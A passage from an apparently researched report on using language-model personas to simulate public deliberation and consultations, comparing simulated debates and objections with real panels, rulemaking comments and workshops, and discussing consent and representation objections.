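Each simulated discussion had six personas, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the full transcript and spoke once. The researchers privately asked each persona which side it was on before the debate and after each round, and kept the answers out of the transcript.

The results looked like deliberation. With GPT-6-sol, between 35 and 50 per cent of personas changed sides, depending on the question. Seven questions had enough personas on both sides to fill an evenly split room, and on six of them the split turned into a clear majority.

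The researchers then ran the same rooms as "sealed monologues". Each persona again spoke three times and answered the same private survey, but it saw only its own earlier turns and never anyone else's. The rooms ended in nearly the same place:

| Policy | Public in favour | Personas in favour before discussion | In favour after debate, out of 6 | In favour after monologue, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
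| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Tax benefits for families, not cash | 56% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Looser income limits on housing loans | 53% | 98% | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Every room started with three personas in favour. On support for families, nearly all the personas that had preferred tax benefits switched to cash, whether or not another persona had argued for it. In five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues was less than half a persona per room.

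Hearing the other personas had some effect. Individual rooms differed more between a debate and a monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. With GPT-6-sol, the extra difference averaged about a third of a persona. Most of it came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were fairly evenly divided at the start.

Some of the switching was noise, since 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers changed when the researchers repeated the survey. But repeating it left the rooms close to an even split. They swung to one side only when the personas spoke, so producing arguments, even for no audience, seems to have been enough to cause the swing.

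Real people also change their minds by reading and thinking alone. The study had no group of people who did only that, so the monologues can't show that personas differ from people in this respect. They do show that an organiser shouldn't treat a persona's change of side as evidence that one resident's argument would persuade another.

Starting opinions also mattered surprisingly little. On six of the seven questions, groups ended with similar opinions whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split. On five questions, real public opinion fell outside the range of the groups' final opinions.

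Reminding each persona of its own survey answer before its first speech, which took one extra line in the prompt, cut the share changing side from 48 per cent to zero with GPT-6-sol and from 40–49 per cent to 1–15 per cent with the other models. In a separate run, personas that opened by arguing an assigned side never left it, but 47 per cent switched when the researchers hid the personas' own speeches from the final survey prompt. The study doesn't establish why a persona's own words keep it from changing side. A council could still make its panel look open-minded or immovable by deleting or adding one sentence, and neither result would be evidence about the town.

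### Why a good transcript proves little

An official who read one of these debates would probably find it convincing. Deliberation researchers often score transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how well speakers justify their views, whether they appeal to the common good and how respectfully they treat others. Jang and colleagues used three of its measures and added one for whether a speaker responds to a specific earlier point. Two language models from other companies scored the transcripts.

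By these standards the debates were fairly good, and they improved in one respect. The share of turns that responded to somebody else rose from 70 per cent in the first round to 94 per cent in the third. But the monologues scored slightly higher than the debates on justification, common good and respect. The researchers also compared ordinary debates with ones in which a reminder or an opening speech had kept every persona on its original side:

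| | Debates in which 47% changed side | Debates in which nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Responding to others (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Personas giving reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

Most of these differences are small, and two human coders who scored a sample of the turns agreed only weakly on justification. But the debates in which nobody changed sides scored much higher on respect.

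The scores measure only the transcript, so they can't detect whether an exchange had any effect on the participants. A persona can politely acknowledge another's point, answer it with a good reason and still give the same survey response it would have given alone. Real participants can do that too, which is why deliberative polls survey people before and after instead of grading their conversation. Whether the arguments in such a transcript are useful to an organiser is a separate question.

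### The Shin-Kori reactors

The study's strongest test uses a real decision. In July 2017 South Korea suspended work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, while a state commission gauged whether the public wanted them finished. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the commission interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and then randomly selected 500 to deliberate, taking account of demographics. Participants heard competing experts, questioned them and talked in small groups. Each received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter from each side, according to Participedia, and half the copies printed the chapters in reverse order. After about a month, the 471 people who finished favoured resuming construction by 59.5 per cent to 40.5, as Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*.

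Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the phone survey's records, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each profile gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their view of the reactors. The personas answered a survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The figures below are percentages in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side, so the panel's final figure differs slightly from the official one.

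| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

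The models' initial results ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, and only Claude-Haiku's was statistically indistinguishable from the panel's. Information slightly raised the panel's support for resuming construction but lowered support in five of the six models. After discussion, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the citizens recommended, although GPT-4.1-mini's majority was tiny.

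The final results differed from the panel's by 10 to 29 points. Assuming that deliberation would change nothing, and reusing the panel's first result of 57.0 per cent, would have given an error of about two points.

The panel's steady percentages exclude undecided people, who fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel at the start to 3.3 per cent by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 per cent. Deliberation seems mainly to have helped people form an opinion, and the newly decided split in a way that kept the balance between the two sides nearly the same.

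The personas reproduced part of this. When the researchers let them reserve judgement, a substantial share of personas began undecided with most models, and that share fell sharply after the debate (from 37 to 9 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini, for instance). But depending on the model, 13 to 29 per cent of the personas would have had to change their final answer to match the panel's split between resuming, halting and undecided.

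The profiles gave the models some useful information. Where real groups differed by more than five points at the start, the models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, far better than in the national surveys. Party affiliation, which the earlier personas lacked, may explain much of the improvement. The models' estimates of support within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

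Telling each persona how its real respondent had first answered brought the final results closer to the panel's, and in five of the six models a majority of personas then favored resuming. This was mostly because the personas stayed on the side they were given.

### Who made the argument, and which power plant

Jang and colleagues also tested whether an argument's stated source affected how personas responded to it. They showed each persona an argument against its current view of the reactors and changed only the label saying who had made it. With GPT-6-sol, 93 per cent of personas switched sides when the argument was labelled as coming from their own previous turn, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was labelled as an expert's, and 18 per cent when it was labelled as another participant's. In all six models, fewer personas switched when the argument was labelled as another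 participant's than when it had no label.

The researchers conclude that personas discount what their peers say, which would help explain why the debates and monologues ended so similarly. But no real participants took this test, and people may also discount strangers' arguments. The first result is less human. Someone who had just decided to support the reactors would presumably be puzzled to read that they had argued the opposite a moment ago, but nearly all the personas adopted that opposite view.

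Another possible problem was that the models' training data might have included the real poll. When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional plant called Garam and removed the date and local place names. No model's result moved more than two points closer to the real one, and three moved further away. Final support for resuming construction fell from 45 to 19 per cent with GPT-6-luna and from 37 to 20 per cent with Claude-Haiku.

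Memory of the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the models got it wrong. If anything, recognising Shin-Kori may have kept some of them closer to the panel. A new council proposal resembles the Garam test, since the model can't have read how residents decided.

The comparison with the panel has limits, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge. The real session lasted three days, with expert presentations, questions and moderators, whereas the personas had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short speeches. Each persona was also based on only five facts about a person. The commission never released individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare totals but not how individuals changed. The researchers also ran all six models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

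A richer simulation might well do better after the discussion. But the thin discussion can't explain the errors in the first survey, which was taken before the discussion, or the similarity between debates and monologues, which used the same materials.

### Drift towards the model's own answer

Earlier experiments suggested that the model's own views steer simulated debates. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater, told only that it was an American, served to reveal the model's default view. The partisans moved towards that view during the debate, even when the third debater was absent.

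Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate as they talked. The researchers contrast this with an English study in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters grew more polarised. They then further trained one model on 2,000 answers it had generated as a partisan persona, which took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card. When they reran the debates with the original personas, both sides shifted in the direction of the training. An organiser could tilt a panel this way without changing the persona descriptions, so publishing the prompts would not reveal it.

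The models in that study are now very old, and the KAIST results suggest a somewhat different kind of drift. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost always put renewable energy ahead of protection against floods and heatwaves. Its Korean personas overwhelmingly chose the reverse, and so did the rooms after debate. There, at least, the discussions converged on the answer the model usually gives with a Korean persona, rather than the one it gives without a persona. Both kinds of drift make minority views disappear, but an organiser can't detect the second by asking the model the same question without a persona.

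How simulated participants' views change also depends on the model. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, simulated the participants of America in One Room and gave them balanced briefings. The real participants' hostility to the other party had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's personas, barely changed among DeepSeek V3's, and fell by 1.04 to 1.42 among those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, five to seven times as much as among the real participants.

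Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Personas from both models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, became less hostile by 0.75, more than three times the change in people who had deliberated. Wali and Tayyab take this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. The result also suggests that much of Gemini's apparent open-mindedness had nothing to do with the briefing. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the real participants had also discussed the issues. Adding discussion to the simulation brought GPT-5.1 closer to people but made Gemini's exaggeration nearly three times worse.

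### Evidence of real influence, and better imitations

Personas sometimes influence each other strongly. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each persona one real participant's starting answer. In the model's ordinary chat mode, 31 per cent of groups agreed unanimously when members couldn't see each other's messages, and 87 per cent did when they could. In its reasoning mode the figures were 91 and 100 per cent, so the personas in that mode mostly reached agreement without seeing each other's messages.

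This qualifies the KAIST finding, though solving a puzzle with a correct answer is a different task from choosing between policies. The simulated groups still reached full agreement more often than the real ones. Among groups in which every human member had spoken, 51 per cent of the real ones did so, compared with 85 per cent of the simulations in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the model couldn't rely on the well-known answer, 74 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. In a much smaller test on the ethics of using AI in hiring, the personas converged less than people did. An organiser therefore can't correct the results by assuming that simulated groups always agree too much.

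Training a model on real discussions seems to help more than better prompts do. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 topics in groups of four and built a digital twin of each person. The spread of private opinions within each group (the standard deviation on a six-point scale) fell during discussion by 0.10 among the real participants and by 0.34 among twins using an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B. After the model was trained on other groups' discussions, the spread among its twins fell by 0.06, much closer to the human figure.

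One participant began and ended the discussion convinced that mainstream news was biased and untrustworthy. The ordinary twin announced a change of opinion and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained twin kept the participant's view. The improvement extended to topics outside the training data, so a council might not have to record its own residents first. But the trained twins still made errors predicting how individuals' opinions changed, and the topics were general, such as euthanasia and astrology. The discussions lasted less than half an hour and had no briefing materials, so they test casual persuasion more than deliberation like that over Shin-Kori.

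Another favourable result comes from Google DeepMind. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used data from the research behind the Habermas Machine to train models to criticise its draft statements on each participant's behalf. When the models' criticisms replaced those of every group member, the revised statements received about the same estimated approval as statements revised using the participants' own criticisms.

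A model estimated approval of the new statements, and no participants rated them. Real people wrote the opinions behind the first draft, so the simulation covered only one step. The researchers observed that the system tends to disregard unusual criticisms, so mistakes in imitating the critics affect it less. They intend the simulated stand-ins for testing and improving such systems before people use them, and say that real people must then evaluate the results.

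## Finding objections and affected groups before people are asked

An organiser looking for gaps in a plan doesn't need personas that match the public or influence each other. Jang and colleagues suggest that simulated discussions may be better suited to raising arguments than to predicting opinion, though they had no data on people's arguments to test this. A council preparing its bus-lane consultation could use a panel to list the people the scheme affects, draft objections they might raise, or find what its leaflet leaves out. Each use needs its own test, because a model that is good at naming affected groups can still be poor at predicting what their members would say.

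### Listing who is affected

Models seem fairly good at naming the obvious groups. In *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025), ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, listed the main groups affected by topics from debate websites, and its lists largely agreed with human judgement and left out few groups. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026), a model and survey respondents named at least one target group in common for 95 per cent of policy initiatives. That is an easy standard, since finding one group out of five would be enough. Policy documents also tend to name the people a policy is aimed at. Consultations more often miss people whom the policy affects by accident, such as the tenants above a shop that loses its loading bay.

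A harder test might use the dataset in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which labels how 206 bills affect 34 kinds of stakeholder. But a model extracted these labels from published expert analyses, so any group the experts overlooked would be missing from them too.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried adding simulated members of missing groups to a three-day citizens' assembly, where nineteen students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. Most of the students already cared about the subject, and no university staff or local residents took part. GPT-4o used automatic transcripts of the students' conversations to create personas for three stakeholders missing from the room, often a local business owner or a member of the facilities staff. The students read each persona's background and its disagreements with what they had said.

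The students agreed strongly that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives. Some of the questions they chose for an expert panel were clear variations on the business-owner personas' questions about what the university's policies would cost small firms. But the students left out most of the generated questions, and some complained that the questions were too general. The prompt had told the model to keep its questions "relatively general", so better instructions might partly fix this.

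After reading about a facilities worker, one student said that people in that job know more about where waste occurs than the university's president does. That is probably true, but the persona had no information about where the waste was. It only gave the students a reason to ask somebody who knew. Fulay and Roy did not ask real business owners or staff whether the personas represented them well, and they had no comparison group doing ordinary role-play.

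### KITA AI and reported disagreement

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists stakeholders and simulates a debate among them. Researchers from the United Nations University, AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria designed it around needs that people at the UN had described to them.

The user first enters a policy scenario, and an optional module searches the web for background. A language model then selects the relevant demographic differences and assigns each persona a set of values, unless the user chooses these directly. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the personas must include at least the main conflicting voices, because the later stages cannot recover a missing one.

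The personas present proposals as structured arguments. To object, a persona has to quote the argument it disputes, and the system treats an objection as conceded if nobody answers it. The system records which arguments conflict and works out whether any proposal survives, without taking a vote. If the personas don't converge, the system reports that as a finding. Its report includes the reasons for each position and an assessment of the proposals against several standards, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

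This is a sensible design for a council, which would learn more from why a pharmacist and a cyclist disagree than from a compromise a model wrote for them. But personas may disagree only because of how somebody set them up. *EJAI* (2026) describes a tool for disputes over data centres that includes an environmental advocate and a corporate executive. Its designers gave these personas opposing positions so that disagreement would stay visible. A user can see the arguments on each side, but can't learn from the tool whether real campaigners and companies would disagree about a particular site. KITA AI fixes positions less firmly, though a persona with assigned values will presumably argue from them.

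Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe two ways to test the system. In backtesting, the system receives a past policy debate, searches only web pages from before the debate ended, and tries to reproduce the outcome. Because the model may have learned the outcome in training, a second test changes the original scenario and checks whether the proposals change accordingly. They report no scores for either test. A high score would show that the system can predict a decision, but not that it can find the objections people raised along the way. The researchers also say that the outputs should not be treated as consultations with the population, and that subject experts need to interpret the arguments.

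### Objections that people really made

Most benchmarks for simulated publics record opinions, so they can't show whether a panel finds the right arguments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It uses public comments on rules proposed by US federal agencies, which invite comments and have to answer the significant ones. The dataset contains 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026, with 43,371 distinct claims identified across 558 sets of proposals. Language models suggest how each rule should change, and another model judges which suggestions match a claim that a person made.

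| | Human claims the model also made | Model claims that matched no human claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 with seven personas | 60.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 with facts from other comments | 28.6% | 75.3% |

The personas represented different kinds of commenter, such as labour unions and industry. With them, GPT-5 found many more of the claims people had made, but mostly because it wrote several times as many claims. About four in five of its claims still matched nothing people had said. Some of these might describe real problems that every commenter missed, but an official would have to read them all to find out.

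The models also missed particular kinds of argument. Arguments from experience made up 5.8 per cent of human claims but only 0.8 per cent of those by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. Procedural arguments made up 15.7 per cent of human claims and 60.3 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. Three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models' claims. People opposed the proposal outright in 30.4 per cent of their claims, while GPT-5-mini did so in 5.1 per cent and usually suggested changes instead. An official who used such a list to prepare for a public meeting would expect suggested changes to the proposal rather than outright opposition.

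When GPT-5 could draw on facts from comments about other rules, a larger share of its claims matched human ones, but it found fewer of the human claims overall. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information more than instructions. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, run with little reasoning, so current models may well do better, though they would still have no experience of working under the rule.

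The information missing from a council's simulated panel is often local and unwritten, such as which underpass floods, or an informal arrangement with the shops that lets market traders unload on the pavement before seven. The council could supply some of it by giving the model its maintenance records and complaint logs, but many residents never report a problem because they assume the council already knows.

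A persona's response might also include a flood that never happened, because the detail suits the character. The council should therefore turn any factual claim in a response into a question for residents or engineers, such as whether the underpass floods. That question is worth asking even if the model invented the flood.

### Checking the consultation material

A model can more easily find gaps in a leaflet, because the leaflet shows what it covers. Singapore's Echo personas, for instance, asked what would happen when a subsidy in a draft announcement ran out. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps with real people and used AI to answer the participants' questions.

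In the study, 200 paid online participants, most of them in Britain, acted as citizens of a fictional city. They learned about a street redesign with more cycle lanes, trees and benches but fewer parking spaces, adapted from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland. About half read text with pictures, and the others got the same facts from narrated 360-degree videos. Everyone could then ask Flo, a factual AI agent, questions and discuss their views with Gustavo, an agent designed to encourage reflection. Both agents used GPT-4o, but neither simulated a resident, so this was not a simulated panel.

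Like the city's own documents, the material left out the project's cost and duration. Of the participants, 36 per cent asked Flo about the cost and 15 per cent about the duration. The researchers had expected these questions from pilot runs and had given the agents the answers, but only participants who asked received them. Others asked whether the new trees would take root or who would collect the leaves. Even on topics the material covered, three-quarters of participants' questions went beyond the information in it.

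The format may have affected which gaps the questions revealed. Topics outside the material accounted for 55 per cent of questions from people who read the text and 46 per cent of questions from people who watched the videos, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Hausladen and colleagues argue that a simulated audience could have suggested the questions about cost and duration, but could not have shown what share of people needed to ask them. In their view, a city can use that share to judge whether an omission matters. They also say their method depends on participants treating the consultation as consequential. They take it as a good sign that people sent an average of about five messages to Flo and eight to Gustavo, even though they could have skipped both.

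They are right about what a simulated audience can't show. But a city hardly needs the percentages for these two gaps, because people ask how much almost any public project will cost and how long it will take. The city could probably have found both gaps with a model or a simple checklist.

It is less clear that the participants treated the consultation as consequential. The researchers acknowledge that they had no stake in the street, and at least 95 per cent of each group approved the project, but half of 64 comments on newspaper articles about the real scheme were negative. The commenters complained most about the design, then about public spending, cyclists' behaviour and pedestrian safety. They aren't typical either, but some may have to live with the result. The 36 per cent of participants who asked about cost were paid strangers, so the share among residents of Lausanne could be quite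 different.

The agents were also poorly suited to drawing out objections. The researchers had written their prepared answers to acknowledge a concern and then argue for the project, and some of these answers attributed objections to habit. Several participants noticed, and one described the AI as a "salesperson". A council that wants to hear objections shouldn't collect them through an agent instructed to rebut them.

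### Scoring a panel against a later consultation

A council could adapt the rulemaking test to its own schemes. It would run the panel, put the list of objections aside, and hold the consultation as usual. Two people would then reduce the panel's output and the residents' responses to distinct objections and match them, without knowing which list came from the panel. If the panel raised *S* objections, residents raised *R*, and *M* were on both lists:

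share found = M ÷ R

share missed = (R − M) ÷ R

share invented = (S − M) ÷ S

Suppose a simulated panel produces 40 objections to a bus lane, and residents later raise 50, of which 20 match the panel's. Before the consultation, a planner with a checklist spends an afternoon listing 25 likely objections. Of these, 18 match the residents' objections, including 14 that the panel also found.

| Hypothetical list | Share found | Share missed | Share invented |
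|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated panel | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Planner with a checklist | 18 of 50 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |

The panel found more objections than the planner, but it added only six to the planner's 18. The council should also check which objections the panel missed. If five of the residents' objections led the council to change the design, and the panel had found only one of them, it would have found 40 per cent of all the objections but only 20 per cent of those that changed the design.

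The scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. In the rulemaking test, 55 to 63 per cent of the models' claims were on the same topic as a real comment but made a different point, and only 8 to 17 per cent were on topics that no commenter had raised. Counting any claim on the same topic as a match would therefore make the models look far more accurate. "People will lose parking" shouldn't count as a match for "the pharmacy's deliveries arrive at eight, when the lane is in use".

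Using a model to summarise the residents' responses first could also distort the scores, because the panel would lose no points for missing a rare objection that the summary had left out. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which examines 1,260 comments on an American food-assistance rule, warns that the usual checks test whether a model has labelled each commenter's stance correctly, not whether the themes it identifies preserve the variety of arguments.

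A real consultation is also an incomplete record of valid objections. If no renters respond, a correct objection from a renter persona will count as invented. The council should therefore have somebody check the simulated objections that no respondent raised before dismissing them.

The test also becomes harder if the council acts on the panel's advice. Suppose a persona points out that the plan has no disabled parking, and the council adds some before publishing it. Residents then have no reason to complain about the lack of disabled parking, so the panel's most useful objection looks made up. The council could record such changes separately, or test the panel on a few schemes without using its output.

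### Speaking as a resident of 2050

Some affected people, most clearly future residents, can't answer a consultation at all, so a council can't score their personas in this way. People who might move into unbuilt homes are a less extreme case, because a council can at least survey people looking for a home nearby.

Higashikagura, a Japanese town of about 10,000 people, used ChatGPT to speak for future residents at a workshop in August 2024. 谷口 and 竹中 (2025) describe the workshop in a report for NIRA, the research institute that ran it with the town. Ten residents, seven of them in junior high school, met twice to discuss education and town planning for 2050. They asked ChatGPT to predict what the town would be like, suggest policies, and say, as a resident of 2050, what the town should start doing now. The organisers had given ChatGPT local statistics, the mayor's annual policy statement,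 an education plan, a survey of residents and photographs of the town.

The young people made some good use of it. At the first meeting, they had complained about infrequent buses and uncomfortable bus stops. At the second, ChatGPT predicted that community buses would help residents stay in touch by 2050, and one participant proposed turning bus stops into places to meet while waiting. The group's ideas went to the committee drawing up the town's long-term plan. But both proposals that 谷口 and 竹中 single out came from ChatGPT's predictions, not from the imaginary resident of 2050.

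The workshop also showed that written sources can make a persona inaccurate. Higashikagura calls itself a "town of flowers", and many web pages repeat this, so ChatGPT rated it highly for its flowers. Several participants said flowers were visible in only a few places, and the researchers had the same impression when they visited.

The choice of documents also affected what ChatGPT said when 谷口 and 竹中 asked it to comment on tourism as a resident of the town. It mentioned that visitor numbers were recovering when given only the mayor's statement, called for more effort when given only the residents' survey, and made both points when given both documents. A simulated resident of 2050 based only on the mayor's statement would probably look back on the mayor's plans with approval.

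谷口 and 竹中 also argue that ChatGPT can point out faults in a policy that influential local people support, because it doesn't defer to those present. Models may not be subject to that social pressure, but the rulemaking results suggest that they tend not to oppose proposals even without it.

Using a model to represent future residents doesn't displace anyone who could have attended, and it may prompt participants to think further ahead. But it can't show them what future residents will want, which will depend partly on what the town decides now. The teenagers were better placed to help, since a 14-year-old at the workshop will be 40 in 2050 and could already say what was wrong with the buses.

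### Practising agreement

Simulation can also prepare people who will take part in a real discussion. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a system for practising how to write a policy that people with different views can support. It uses recorded interviews with 90 Americans. The user drafts a policy, on the minimum wage for example, and a model uses each interview to predict how strongly that person would support it. The user can then play clips of the person explaining their experiences and views, revise the draft, and see how the predicted support changes.

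A study tested Agora on 44 university students. Some used the full system, while a control group saw only the distribution of predicted support. Students with the full system rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.72 in the control group. Their policies also acknowledged other perspectives more often, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 in the control group.

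But both groups ended with similar predicted support, roughly 70 to 75 per cent. One student in the control group described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself" to win people over. The researchers had offered a $50 bonus for the most popular policies, and they acknowledge that popularity isn't the same as quality. An official who practised with this scoring system might learn to write vaguely.

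The recordings also make the predictions seem more certain than they are. The predictions matched 82 per cent of the interviewees' own votes on the two starting policies, but the interviewees never saw the students' drafts. For each draft, the model picks clips that support its prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the user hears a real interviewee apparently explaining a position the interviewee doesn't hold.

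Ravi and colleagues intend Agora as preparation for face-to-face deliberation. They have not yet tested whether practising with it helps anyone reach agreement with real people.

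## Speaking for people who have not authorised it

The interviewees in Agora can't tell a student that the system has predicted their vote wrongly, and they have no say over the clips it plays to support the prediction. A better model would make fewer wrong predictions, but it wouldn't give the interviewees any more control. Much of the opposition to simulated panels is about this lack of control, so even much greater accuracy wouldn't resolve that opposition.

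### If the panel were never wrong

Suppose the council has a digital twin of every adult in town, and each twin gives exactly the answer that the real person would give if asked about the bus lane that day. The council runs the panel on Monday, finds 54 per cent in favour and reads every objection. It now knows as much about local opinion as it could have learned from any consultation, and it approves the scheme on Tuesday.

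Even so, no resident has objected to anything. People choose whether to object, and their reasons go beyond disliking a scheme. A shopkeeper might keep quiet because she needs the council's help with her lease, or she might offer to drop her objection in return for a loading bay. A perfect twin would predict that offer too, but she would have no agreement to hold the council to, and she might not hear about the bus lane until workers came to paint it.

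Medical consent works in a similar way. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because permission comes from the patient's agreement. If the patient is unconscious and the operation can't wait, the surgeon may act on what the patient would probably have wanted. Prediction is a reasonable substitute there because nobody can ask the patient, but a council doesn't have that justification, since it can ask its residents.

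Most consultations don't seek consent, but even a weak one lets people act in ways the organiser hasn't planned for. They can refuse to answer, or go away and organise, as residents of New Haven did after officials asked them for a show of hands. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, apply Arnstein's ladder to the design of AI systems and argue that real control would include being able to refuse a system altogether. They want researchers to ask on whose terms people contribute, as well as what they contribute. A persona can produce a refusal, but the council can delete the refusal and run the prompt again.

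### The case against substitution

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) develop this objection most fully in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, although they write about research and technology development, not planning. They reviewed 16 proposals for using language models in place of human participants, of which 13 were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products. One was the paper by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon sampling. Ten proposals were broadly in favour of substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. As reasons for substitution, fourteen mentioned speed and scale, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm. The reviewers started from proposals they had noticed in journals and on social media, so these counts don't show how common each view is.

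Some of Agnew and colleagues' objections are practical. Models make up facts, keep the attitudes of the period when they were trained, represent minority opinions badly, and can't supply evidence such as reaction times. They accept that technical progress might solve all of these problems, but they think a better model would not resolve the conflict between replacing people with models and three values they call representation, inclusion and understanding.

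Agnew and colleagues take the ideas of representation and inclusion from Arnstein. Representation means making people's views and needs present in a process that responds to them, and inclusion means giving those people power over it. The idea of understanding comes from the philosophy of social science. A researcher who watches somebody choose "two" on a seven-point scale can interpret the choice by imagining being in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues ask what the researcher could conclude if an alien made the same choice. They think researchers can imagine themselves in a language model's place only to a very limited extent, even though its training data came from people.

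A perfect panel would answer part of this objection. If the council updated its twins as residents changed their minds, the residents' views would be present in at least a limited sense. A council can also use a reliable prediction without sharing a twin's point of view, so the argument about understanding matters more to psychologists than to planners.

The argument about inclusion does not depend on how accurate the simulation is. Agnew and colleagues point out that people who take part can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent and resist. Replacing them with a model passes some of these powers to developers and removes others. For example, a participant who thinks a study is unethical can go to a regulator or a journalist, and nobody can do that once a model replaces the participant. Agnew and colleagues are especially critical of proposals to simulate women and racial minorities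 for the sake of diversity, because this responds to a history of exclusion by leaving the same people out again.

Agnew and colleagues don't rule out every form of substitution. Participants could help set the agenda, monitor whether their substitutes present their concerns properly, and have a way to seek redress. Some people may also be glad to give up participating, but Agnew and colleagues say somebody should ask them first.

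### Interviewers who tried it

Qualitative researchers noticed similar problems when they tried simulation themselves. Between March and June 2024, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues asked 19 of them to bring a transcript from one of their own studies (*'Simulacrum of Stories'*, 2024). Each researcher described a participant to GPT-4-turbo, interviewed the resulting persona for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared its answers with the transcript.

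Most of the researchers were sceptical beforehand, and the similarities surprised them. One had studied older people in care homes, and the model's remarks about having no control over daily routines closely matched what they had told him. Another was impressed by the level of detail. The differences became clearer as the conversations went on. The model tended to merge several people's experiences into one account, which one researcher called a "simulacrum of stories". A simulated worker also praised workplace software for benefits that, according to the researcher who had studied the software, managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience.

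Kapania and colleagues group the researchers' concerns into six limitations, one of which is the loss of participants' autonomy, agency and consent. Real participants had often rejected the premise of a question. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps told drivers too little, but some drivers said they had all the information they needed about their work history. The model rarely disagreed like this unless the researcher prompted it to. People also came to interviews with their own aims. For example, students unhappy with remote teaching during the pandemic wanted somebody to hear their complaints.

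Participants could also decline to talk. One researcher remembered a gig worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive practice but didn't want to discuss it. A model can answer on the worker's behalf, and a more accurate answer does more harm because it discloses more of what the worker chose to keep private.

The interviewees also worried about the people whose online posts helped train the model. One compared using these posts to making AI art from artists' work without their permission. A simulated panel can therefore lack consent from both the people it is supposed to represent and the people whose writing it draws on.

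All 19 researchers worked in the United States, most of them at universities, and they had professional reasons to dislike a machine that conducts interviews without people. The model is also old, and a newer one might challenge a bad question more often. But the researchers who saw some use for simulation mostly suggested tasks in which it doesn't speak for anyone, such as trying out interview questions or training beginners, and they disagreed even about these.

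### Authorisation and accountability

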